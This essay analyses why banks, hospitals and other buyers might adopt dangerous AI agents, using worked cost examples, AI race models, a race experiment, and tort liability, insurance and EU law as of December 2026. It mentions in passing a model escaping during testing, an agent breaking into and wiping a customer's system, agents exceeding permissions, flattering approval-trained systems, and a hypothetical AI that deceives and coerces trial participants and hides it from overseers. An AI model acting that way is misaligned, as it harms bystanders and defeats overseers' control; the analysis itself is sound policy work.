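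Shah hoped early failures would lead people to correct the underlying problem. Christiano worries that repairing small failures promptly might prevent the medium-sized ones that would make people act, and that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a fairly clear warning, so Christiano's first fear has not come true so far. Carlsmith thinks even clear warnings may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet emissions are still a problem.

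*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If it is interrupted, control may not keep passing to AI year after year. A long interruption would give buyers time to see what they had come to depend on and to train people again, but a short one would do much less. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, customers had a replacement within two months.

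### Deciding that the risk is low

A buyer may also stop believing the system is dangerous. Carlsmith expects some decision-makers to be overconfident. He notes that their estimate of the risk will depend partly on how hard they look for evidence, and a board afraid of losing customers has a motive not to look very hard.

It need not be dishonest, either. The bank in the earlier example knew only that the chance of disaster was between 1 and 30 percent, and the new agent was the better choice on average if the chance was below 10 percent. The board might assume 15 percent and wait while no competitor was using the agent, then assume 5 percent and buy it after two competitors had. Both estimates fit what the board knew, and the directors could sincerely believe either.

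Other people, and even the system itself, may encourage the lower estimate. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from AI to influence public opinion and policy, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Hendrycks points out that developers train AI systems on human approval, which can teach a system to tell people what they want to hear. A bank that asked its agent to assess the agent's own safety would have to allow for this bias.

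This is the hardest of the five mechanisms to test, because a bank that has talked itself into buying looks much like one that has correctly judged the risk to be low. If buyers lowered their risk estimates after their competitors adopted, without new evidence about the system, that would suggest they had talked themselves into it. One remedy is to give the decision to someone who gains nothing from the purchase, such as an outside inspector. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments will also be under pressure to favour AI. But many governments did eventually restrict smoking despite the tobacco industry's influence.

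If buyers adopt mainly because they persuade themselves that the system is safe, the two views are closer than they seem, since both could accept that a buyer who still believed it was dangerous would wait. Carlsmith's claim is more pessimistic. He thinks it plausible that nearly all the reasonably cautious people in charge will eventually know that the systems are dangerous, and that the systems will be used anyway.

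### Questions that divide the two views

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and the answers probably differ from one kind of buyer to another.

1. How much does waiting cost? If a buyer can catch up later by purchasing a newer version, caution is cheap. If its competitors will have taken its customers by then, or a hostile state will have a lasting advantage, even a very worried buyer may adopt.
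2. Who pays for the harm? A bank that pays for the damage its agent does has a reason to prefer a safer one even when it is in a hurry. If strangers bear the loss, it may buy the dangerous agent even when waiting would cost it very little.
3. Can a buyer tell which system is safer? If not, it can refuse them all or restrict whichever it buys, but it can't reward the more careful developer. Waiting is then useful only if better evidence is on its way.
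4. Does a safer system arrive in time? It has to come before waiting has cost the buyer too much, or before the buyer depends so heavily on the dangerous system that it can't afford to switch. A newer system, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, is not necessarily a safer one.

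## What it costs to wait

A buyer that waits for a safer system gives up what the current one would have earned in the meantime, and may lose customers to competitors that did not wait. In return, it avoids any accidents the current system would have caused and the expense of replacing it later.

Suppose a dangerous agent would earn the bank b = $10 million a year before accidents. The chance of an accident in any year is p = 10 percent, and an accident costs L = $60 million, so the agent earns an average of 10 − 0.1 × 60 = $4 million a year. A safer rival will go on sale in exactly one year, and the bank will use it for five years. It does the same work with a 1 percent chance of the same accident each year, so it earns an average of $9.4 million a year. Switching agents costs S = $7 million, because staff must learn the new one and engineers must reconnect it to the bank's records. Installing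 a first agent costs the same this year or next, so that cost doesn't affect the choice. For simplicity, assume the bank cares only about averages and values a dollar next year as much as a dollar today.

If the bank waits, it earns nothing for a year and then 5 × 9.4 = $47 million. If it adopts now and replaces the agent next year, it earns 4 + 47 − 7 = $44 million. So the bank waits, even though the dangerous agent would have made money.

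Competition can reverse the decision to wait. Suppose the bank also loses c = $5 million of business to competitors if it goes a year without an agent. Waiting is now worth $42 million and adopting is still worth $44 million, so the bank adopts the agent, even though it considers it as dangerous as before.

The bank may also adopt the dangerous agent without pressure from competitors if it doesn't pay for the whole loss from an accident. If contracts or the law leave it with a third of the loss, or $20 million, the dangerous agent earns it $8 million a year and the safer one $9.8 million. Adopting now yields $8 million + $49 million − $7 million = $50 million, and waiting yields $49 million.

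A single rule covers these cases. Both plans end with five years of the safer agent, so those years cancel out. Adopting now adds a year's average earnings, b − pL, and keeps the business that waiting would have lost, c, but the bank must later pay S. Provided that it really would replace the agent when the safer one arrives, it does better to adopt now if

b − pL + c > S.

The bank goes back to waiting if the possible accident is bad enough. If L is $200 million, the dangerous agent loses the bank $10 million a year on average, and the bank waits even if competitors take $5 million of its business. But if the bank bears only a third of the $200 million, the left side of the rule comes to about 8.3, and it adopts again. If switching is free (S = 0), the bank can use the dangerous agent for a year and then switch, so it has no reason to wait as long as the agent makes a net gain.

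| Case ($ million) | b − pL + c | S | Adopt now, replace later | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 4 | 7 | 44 | 47 | Wait |
| Waiting loses 5 to competitors | 9 | 7 | 44 | 42 | Adopt |
| Bank bears a third of the loss | 8 | 7 | 50 | 49 | Adopt |
| Accident costs 200, competitors take 5 | −5 | 7 | 23 | 35 | Wait |
| Switching is free | 4 | 0 | 51 | 47 | Adopt |

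The proviso about replacing the agent matters because the bank may keep the dangerous one even after a safer one is available. If the bank bears only a tenth of the original $60 million loss, the dangerous agent earns it $9.4 million a year and the safer one $9.94 million. Switching would gain it 5 × 0.54 = $2.7 million over five years but cost $7 million, so the bank would not switch. On these figures, that happens whenever the bank bears less than about 26 percent of the loss. The developer of the safer agent then loses the sale because the bank adopted the more dangerous one first.

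Restricting what a system may do can change its earnings, the cost of an accident and the cost of replacing it. Suppose the bank lets the agent draft letters but not move money, so that the agent earns $5 million, an accident costs $10 million and replacing the agent costs only $1 million. The average gain is still $4 million a year, but that now exceeds the replacement cost, so the bank adopts. A buyer that can't decide whether to wait may therefore do better to look for a use that is easy to abandon.

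### Waiting to learn

The bank in this example knew the chance of an accident. If a bank doesn't know this, waiting may have a further benefit, which economists call option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave the standard account in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They argue that an investment that is profitable on average may still be worth postponing if the firm can't easily undo it and will know more later. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to decide with better information.

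Suppose the yearly chance of an accident is either 1 percent or 30 percent, equally likely, and the bank will learn which after a year. No safer rival is coming. An accident again costs $60 million, so on average the agent either earns $9.4 million a year or loses $8 million. If the bank adopts now and the chance is 1 percent, it earns 6 × 9.4 = $56.4 million over six years. If the chance is 30 percent, it loses $8 million in the first year and pays another $7 million to get out. Adopting now is therefore worth $20.7 million on average. If the bank waits, it earns $47 million over the remaining five years if the chance is 1 percent and nothing if it is 30 percent, for an average of $23.5 million. Waiting is worth $2.8 million more, though adopting now would also be profitable. If leaving cost nothing, adopting now would average $24.2 million, slightly more than waiting.

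Firms may also delay because they expect better products. In *On Technological Expectations* (1976), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that a firm may sensibly put off buying a machine that already beats its old one if it expects an improved version soon. Such firms are avoiding a purchase that will soon be out of date, though they can look backward or timid. Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman modeled this idea in 1984. In their model, a firm upgrades once the best available technology is far enough ahead of its own, and how far depends on how fast it expects technology to improve. If progress stalls, the firm may buy a product it had passed over.

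Steven Grenadier and Allen Weiss (1997) described four patterns among buyers facing a series of innovations. Some buy every version, and others buy an early one and keep it. Some skip a version and buy the next, as the bank does when it waits for the safer rival. The fourth group waits until a new version appears and then buys the old one. A cautious hospital could have good reason to do this, because by then other hospitals have used the old version for a year and any common faults have had time to show.

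This research was not about dangerous products, but its reasoning applies to buyers of them with little adjustment if greater safety counts as one of the expected improvements. But the bank has to learn something by waiting, and the chance of an accident in its own payments department may only become clear when some bank uses the agent for payments.

Two economics papers about how fast society should adopt AI differ on this point. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that raises productivity but may cause a disaster. Industries that have adopted it may not be able to abandon it in time. They find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up, because society learns about the danger over time. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity and is large enough, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt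 more slowly. They also find that firms adopt too fast when they don't bear all of the damage.

Joshua Gans replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. If they learn mainly by using AI, delay postpones the discovery along with the harm, and faster adoption may be better. His argument is stronger when users can reverse their decision to adopt, as one would expect from the role of S in the bank's rule.

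Gans seems right about the faults that appear only in ordinary work, such as an agent's habits with a particular bank's invoices. But his argument requires that the harms be small enough to survive and clear enough to notice, and that buyers be able to stop using the system. Where one of those conditions fails, Acemoglu and Lensman are more convincing. Under either account of society's interest, each bank would still rather learn from its competitors' accidents than from its own. If every bank waits for that reason, nobody learns anything by waiting.

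A pilot project is a compromise between waiting and full adoption. In the example with an unknown risk, the bank might be able to learn about the risk only by using the agent. If it gives the agent a tenth of the work for a year, the gains, losses and cost of leaving are all a tenth as large. The average result is about $23.2 million, which is better than the $20.7 million from full adoption and nearly as good as the result with free information. This assumes that the bank learns as much from a tenth of the work as from all of it, which is optimistic if accidents are rare.

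### Acting before a rival does

Fear of a rival can cancel the value of waiting. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed this in a 1985 paper, *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, about two firms that can each buy a technology whose price is falling. Both would like to wait, but whoever buys first gains at the other's expense. If one firm plans to buy in June, the other would prefer May, so the first has reason to choose April. The date keeps getting earlier until being first is no better than being second. This theory is about adopters, so it applies to buyers of AI more directly than most of the literature on AI races does.

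Two banks facing the starting figures would be in a similar position. If both wait, each earns $47 million. If both adopt now, each earns $44 million. Suppose a bank that adopts alone takes $5 million of business from the other. It then earns $49 million and the other earns $42 million. Each bank earns more by adopting, whatever the other does, but if both adopt, each earns $3 million less than if both had waited.

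The result depends on how much the early adopter gains. If it has to cut its prices to win customers, it might gain only $2 million while the other bank still loses $5 million. Adopting alone is then worth $46 million, less than the $47 million from waiting together. Neither bank wants to go first, but each will follow if the other does. Banks in this position would both wait without a ban if each had reliable knowledge that the other was still waiting.

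States may face stronger pressure. Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe, when the theory of option value predicts delay. Tan's explanation is preemption. In his model, which also appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), longer safety research makes a good outcome more likely, with diminishing returns, and deploying with no testing almost guarantees a bad one. Each side has to weigh the benefit of more research against the prospect of winning the race. They are racing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An army buying an AI agent for logistics isn't competing for anything so decisive, although one choosing an AI system to direct its weapons might think it was.

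### What the race models say about buyers

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race between developers in which buyers affect the outcome. In each round, developers choose whether to follow safety precautions. Those that ignore them move faster and take a larger share of the market. But with some probability the public finds out, and then nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing from that round.

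In a simple model where buyers refuse a product once they learn it is unsafe, an unsafe developer that moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival takes 60 percent of the market, against 50 percent if it had also been safe. Leaving aside the prize for winning the race and the cost of the precautions, the extra speed stops being worthwhile once the chance of being found out exceeds one in six. This is encouraging for the view that buyers can discipline developers, but it depends on the assumption that they refuse. The bank in the example knew about the danger from the beginning and sometimes bought the agent anyway.

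An experiment also gives some evidence of how people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as two companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied split it.

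A winner could still lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. People chose Unsafe frequently in all three groups. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people facing a maximum of 90 percent did not choose Unsafe less often than those facing 60 percent, and people who disliked risk in a separate test were not more careful.

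Their rival's last choice was a better guide. In the researchers' fullest statistical model, a participant who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Participants also tended to play more safely when ahead than when behind, but this evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the effect of position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The effect also varied with the participant's own previous choice. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

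The game's rules also strongly rewarded taking a small risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a participant who does the same gets half the prize, or 50. Choosing Unsafe once wins all 100, with only a 10 percent risk of losing the prize even in the 90 percent group (0.9 × 1/9), for an average of 90. A bank rarely faces a contest in which falling slightly behind loses it half the total prize. The experiment makes it plausible that managers, even those who dislike risk, will copy a competitor's risks, but the tendency could be much stronger or weaker in a real bank. The experiment also left out harm to others, since each player's risk affected only that player.

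*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until they decide to stop permanently. The further the leader goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2 percent if its rival stood still. The firm continues if that month brings a 1 percent chance of disaster, and stops if the chance is 3 percent. When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the point where the percentage gain in profits equals the percentage chance of disaster. The competing firms still go at least as far as a monopolist would, and possibly further.

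The result can be much worse when information is slow or unreliable. If a firm would learn only after a long delay that its rival had stopped, neither may ever stop, which makes the disaster certain. The same can happen if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be irrational and never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first, and if both do this, they both continue.

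A bank can't apply this model directly to its own purchases, because in the model the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. But the value of seeing what competitors are doing carries over. In the example where an early adopter gains only $2 million, two banks will both wait if each can check on the other. If they can't, a rumour might lead both to adopt. A banking regulator could publish which tasks banks have given to agents, which would be easier than verifying a secret research programme.

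Buyers also have an advantage over the firms in that model because they can reverse a decision to wait. A bank can wait this month and buy next month if its competitor has bought. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is a closer comparison, since its firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader holds back until safety research or its rival catches up. For risks in between, either outcome can be self-sustaining.

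Suppose, in the model, that both firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if they both raced, and that safety advances at half their top speed. If the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety they get, both are better off keeping pace with safety once that risk exceeds 10 percent a year (half of 20). They may still race when the risk is somewhat higher, because each would need to trust the other to hold back. Faster progress on safety and patience about profits both make restraint easier to sustain. Hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. A bank that secretly tested an agent for six months would create the same problem among banks.

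*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share they put into speed. Above a certain market size, they keep racing even though they expect, on average, to be worse off than if AGI were never built. Wioletta Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

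Suppose a firm that races has a 20 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and faces a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 200. On average it loses 40 (20 − 60). If dropping out only reduces the chance of catastrophe to 28 percent, the firm would lose an average of 56, so it does better by racing even though it expects to lose either way.

This reasoning applies even more strongly to a buyer, whose refusal does less to prevent a catastrophe than a developer's withdrawal would. It also implies that L in the bank's rule should include only losses that adopting makes more likely, and should exclude a catastrophe that would reach the bank whether or not it adopts.

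The remedies for a race between AI developers apply less well to the organizations that adopt AI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reducing the number of developers can make the race safer, but merging hospitals to slow their adoption of AI would not be a realistic policy. They also find that a developer can slow its rivals by convincingly committing itself to caution. A bank's commitment would have that effect only if its competitors had been adopting AI for fear of falling behind it.

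### How soon a comparable rival arrives

The worked example assumed a wait of one year. If the wait is w years, the bank forgoes w times as much, and the rule becomes w(b − pL + c) > S. With the starting figures and $5 million a year lost to competitors, adopting now is better only if the wait is longer than 7/9 of a year, or a little over nine months. If nothing is lost to competitors, the wait has to be longer than 21 months.

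Actual waits for an equally capable system have been much shorter than that. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, through June 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

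Seven weeks is too short an estimate for a buyer who wants a different supplier. In eight of the 17 changes of lead in Epoch AI's dated scores, OpenAI overtook its own earlier model. A new version from the same developer may be safer, but a bank that distrusts the developer gains little from it. For the 16 leading models from Claude 3 Opus up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the median time for another company to match the leader was 90 days. The shortest wait was 16 days, when OpenAI's o3 passed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the longest was 216 days, for another company to match o3.

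Even the long wait may be partly due to how it was measured. Within 84 days of o3's release, xAI's Grok 4 had come within 0.15 points of it, a gap that is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score and that a bank would hardly notice. But an overall score is a poor guide to which agent is best at matching invoices, and a hospital's lawyers still have to approve a model after its release.

Some buyers must wait longer. A hospital that won't send patient records to an outside company may need an open-weight model, which it can run on its own computers. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. Some comparable systems are also not for sale to everyone. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

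If a three-month wait were always enough, the bank in the example would lose only 0.25 × 9 = $2.25 million to competitors by waiting, and would avoid a $7 million change of systems. Only a buyer that was losing far more to its competitors, or that could switch systems very cheaply, would have reason to adopt the dangerous system first.

But the index measures capability, and a rival that matches a model's score may be just as dangerous. Suppose that a comparable rival appears every three months and that each has a 50% chance of being clearly safer. The wait for a safer one then averages six months and costs the bank $4.5 million, so the bank still waits. If the chance is one in three, the wait averages nine months and costs $6.75 million, which makes the choice almost even. If the chance is one in four, the wait averages a year, and the bank adopts the dangerous agent now. The bank would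 also have to check that a rival was safer, which would lengthen the wait.

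## Liability and insurance

In several of the bank's examples, the decision depended on how much of the loss the bank would have to pay. This suggests a third view, that a buyer's caution matters less than who pays for the harm. A board that has never worried about AI will be careful if developers and buyers have to pay for all the harm they cause, and a worried board may still buy if they don't.

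In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that training and deploying frontier AI systems creates risks for other people, and that the standard remedy is to make whoever creates such a risk bear its cost. He favours a tax for climate change, because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly easy to estimate, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. The risk added by an AI company's decision is hard to estimate beforehand, but he expects that people will often be able to trace the harm to a particular system and to those who built and used it. He would therefore rely mainly on tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. He writes mostly about developers, but his argument also covers firms that deploy their systems, such as a bank.

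### How the law divides a loss

Suppose a bank tells its AI agent to recover an overdue payment, and the agent breaks into a customer's accounting system and wipes it. Under a negligence rule, the customer has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care, for example that the bank gave the agent passwords it didn't need or that the developer skipped ordinary tests. If both were careful, the customer bears the loss.

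Under strict liability, the responsible party pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to activities that remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples.

Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, so the developer would usually pay, not the bank. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes American product liability as a mix of strict liability and rules close to negligence. He says it doesn't cover a model that escapes while its developer is testing it, so if he is right, it would not have helped Hugging Face.

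The choice between negligence and strict liability can decide whether a bank buys an agent at all. Suppose the agent would earn the bank $10 million a year but, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 5 percent chance each year of doing $300 million of damage to strangers. Under strict liability the bank would pay an average of $15 million a year in damages, for a net loss of $5 million, so it doesn't buy the agent. Under negligence it buys the agent and takes the precautions, because it then owes nothing for an accident. Steven Shavell notes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that negligence has this weakness in general, since it can make people carry out an activity carefully without giving them a reason to avoid it.

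Strict liability can also deter a firm from adopting a system that would do more good than harm. If the same agent also saves the bank's customers $8 million a year, and the bank can't charge them for it, the total benefit is $18 million against $15 million of harm. The strictly liable bank still refuses, because its own gain is only $10 million. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence. His example is a developer deciding whether to release an open model that can find security holes, which might help defenders more than attackers. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately. That could work if a government knew which uses deserved a subsidy, but this would be hard to judge for something as general as an AI agent.

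Some harm falls outside American tort law. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily to investigate the intrusions and protect itself. The company currently has no redress in tort. A developer also has no duty in tort to prevent the financial loss when its model wrongly makes or accepts a contract offer. He wants courts to consider extending the duty of care to such cases. He would also let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction, so a victim would not have to find out which safety test the developer had skipped.

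Contracts can shift losses between an AI developer and the firm using its system. Suppose a court orders a bank to pay a customer $60 million because of a fault in a developer's AI agent. A liability cap limits what the bank can recover from the developer, and software suppliers often set it at the fees the buyer paid over the previous year. If the bank paid $2 million in fees, it would bear the other $58 million. An indemnity, a supplier's promise to cover the buyer's losses or legal claims, shifts more of the loss to the developer. If the developer had promised to cover such claims up to $40 million, the bank would bear $20 million. An indemnity limited to copyright claims would not help here. States can also give indemnities, as some have to vaccine makers. The bank's customer never signed the contract, so these terms don't bind them, and they may be able to sue the developer directly.

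How liability is divided between developer and bank matters in practice because each controls different precautions. Only the developer can train the agent to respect its permissions, and only the bank can decide which passwords to give it. If the developer pays for every accident and charges all banks the same price, the bank has little reason to keep a clerk checking payments. If a cap leaves nearly all the losses to the bank, the developer has little to lose unless banks notice the fault and go elsewhere. Apart from these incentives, the division might matter very little, as long as one of the two pays for harm to strangers. If the developer has to bear accidents that cost $6 million a year on average, it can charge the bank $6 million more, and the agent is no more attractive to the bank than if the bank had paid for the accidents itself.

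### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

The threat of a lawsuit has less effect on a firm that could not pay the damages, which lawyers call a judgment-proof firm. Suppose a firm with assets of $100 million has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Society's expected loss is $10 million, but the firm's is only $1 million, because it can't lose more than it has. The firm would therefore reject a $5 million precaution that would prevent the harm, even though society would be better off with it.

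Liability does least to restrain small firms and firms close to failure, because they have little to lose. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because it has only $100 million to lose. His model covers anyone whose activity can harm others, so it also applies to buyers of AI systems. A large bank could pay for most of the accidents its invoice agent might cause. A ten-person firm could use the same agent, with the same ability to break into other companies' systems, and go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims.

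A negligence rule partly corrects this, because a firm that takes proper care isn't liable. Suppose a firm has $400 million, and a $3 million precaution would cut the chance of the harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution would save society $5 million on average. Under strict liability, it would save the firm only 0.005 × 400 = $2 million, so the firm wouldn't take it. Under negligence, it would save the firm 0.01 × 400 = $4 million, so the firm would take it. A firm with $100 million would reject the precaution under either rule.

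Insurance could cover harm that a firm can't pay for, but the firms least able to pay have the least reason to buy it. Shavell describes someone with $30,000 who considers insuring against a liability of $100,000. Seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that legally requiring such people to insure tends to make them more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions, and less careful if it can't. The requirement may also keep out poorer firms whose activities are worthwhile. An insurer could easily check that the bank had blocked its agent from making payments, but would find it harder to check whether the clerk reads what he approves.

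No firm or insurer could pay for the largest disasters that people fear from AI. Weil proposes charging for them in advance, through punitive damages in cases that could have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages. A company that had bought the system to run its trials could have to pay part of this.

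The proposal gives firms a reason to worry about disasters they could never pay for, but the award itself may be too large to collect. Many buyers don't have $2 billion, so they would still be judgment-proof, though the shortfall would be smaller. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. If the requirement also applied to buyers, a bank that suspected an agent was dangerous would at least learn how much an insurer would charge to cover the risk.

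Weil admits that American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In his example, the ratio is 200 to 1. The scheme also depends on smaller failures happening first. In an online discussion, Weil accepted that the scheme could give companies strong incentives to eliminate the warning signs without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore limit punitive damages to cases where the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

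Weil is replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024). On his account, they wanted tort law mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrived. They worried that courts would adapt too slowly and that irrational developers would carry on despite the threat of liability. They also suggested the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the liability of nuclear operators, as a possible model. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He agrees that courts are slow, and wants legislatures to set the liability rules.

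Ramakrishnan's later article raises a more serious problem, which is that liability gives companies a reason not to look for dangers in their own products, or not to publish what they find, because victims can use the evidence against them. Every industry has this problem, but society depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of AI. He also warns that a company facing ruin from one lawsuit may take even greater risks to earn enough to survive, because it has little left to lose. He suggests extra damages against developers that fail to investigate or disclose harms, and personal liability for directors who hired no independent inspectors before a catastrophe. But he doubts that these changes would be enough, and concludes that governments need to regulate developers before harm occurs.

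These objections are good reasons not to rely on liability alone, and even Weil would add regulation where lawsuits don't work, such as for some open models. But the objections don't show that buyers would behave better without liability. Buyers can also incriminate themselves by testing a system. If the bank tests an agent and finds that it exceeds its permissions once in every 500 tasks, a customer's lawyer may later ask why the bank used it anyway.

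### When liability pushes firms to adopt

The threat of a lawsuit can push firms to adopt new technology rather than wait. In March 1928, two tugs lost the two coal barges they were towing in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radios, on which their crews could have heard the weather warnings in time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand upheld the finding that the lack of radios made the tugs unseaworthy, so their owner was liable.

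The tugs' owner had done what most of its competitors did. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, and any radios on the other lines' tugs were ones that crew members had brought aboard. In a passage that Jim Whitney uses in an economics course, Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged," so courts must decide what care requires. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of cases that cite the decision, shows courts still quoting it around 2000, including in a train derailment case.

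A hospital that declined to use AI to check its scans could one day face the same argument, if the system was cheap and found tumours that doctors missed. But Hand relied on the fact that the radios cost little and worked reasonably well. A bank that refuses an AI agent because the developer has reported that the agent exceeds its permissions is in a much stronger position than the tug owner.

The decision can also support restrictions. A court could find a bank negligent for letting its AI agent make payments unchecked, even if every other bank did the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI safety standards already have legal force in this way, because American courts ask what was reasonable and not merely what was common.

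Some evidence from the food industry suggests that liability can discourage firms from adopting AI. In *Safer not to know?*, Alexander, Smith and Ivanek (2023) studied AI that predicts or detects hazards. For example, a camera that guides a weeding robot might also reveal animal faeces near the crop. Once the farm knows about the contamination, it may have to stop production or recall food, and if it does nothing, a court may hold it liable. A farm without the camera is less exposed to this liability. According to their interviews, lawyers may sometimes advise clients who already comply with the law not to adopt such systems.

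The interviews provide little evidence of how often this happens. They covered 66 people, but 45 belonged to the research institute that paid for the study, and only a few participants described the problem. Alexander and colleagues don't report how many firms turned a system down, and they say their data can't show how much legal worries matter compared with other reasons for adopting or refusing. Some companies instead adopted as much new technology as they could, believing that knowing about hazards would protect their reputation. These may be the larger companies, which can better afford to fix the hazards they find.

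The food firms feared that an accurate system would reveal hazards already in their plants, whereas a cautious bank fears that a new agent will create hazards. Liability could therefore make firms slower to adopt a safety tool while doing little to stop them from adopting a dangerous agent whose victims can't sue.

A food firm that prefers not to know about hazards is relying on courts to judge it by what its competitors know. That is probably safe while detection systems are new and expensive. But judging by the tug case, a court could blame the firm for not having a system once it is cheap and reliable. Alexander and colleagues discuss one remedy that would speed this up by letting courts presume that a firm was careless if it failed to use an AI system that might have revealed the hazard. They also suggest a trial period in which firms using these systems would be treated with some leniency,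 and an expiry date after which the predictions would have no legal value. An expiry date might persuade more firms to look for hazards, but it could also deprive victims of evidence they need.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive lets individuals claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but a bank could not use it to recover money that its AI agent paid to the wrong supplier.

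The directive may make adoption slightly more attractive to some buyers. If a defective AI system injures a hospital's patient, the patient can now more easily sue the developer, so the hospital may bear less of the loss. The developer may raise its price in response. But a hospital that knew about the defect and used the system anyway could still face a negligence claim under national law.

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's carelessness with an AI system had caused their loss. *Artificial Intelligence in Foodborne Pathogen Detection from Sensing to Food Safety Systems*, a review that also covers the law, notes that the withdrawal leaves questions about causation, evidence and how to divide responsibility partly to each country's courts. A bank operating in several countries may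 therefore bear a different share of the same kind of loss in each.

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on buyers. A firm that uses a "high-risk" system, such as one that assesses whether a person is likely to repay a loan, must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. If the firm has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or basic rights, it must suspend its use, even if the system is profitable, and inform the maker and the authorities. An agent that only matched payments to invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

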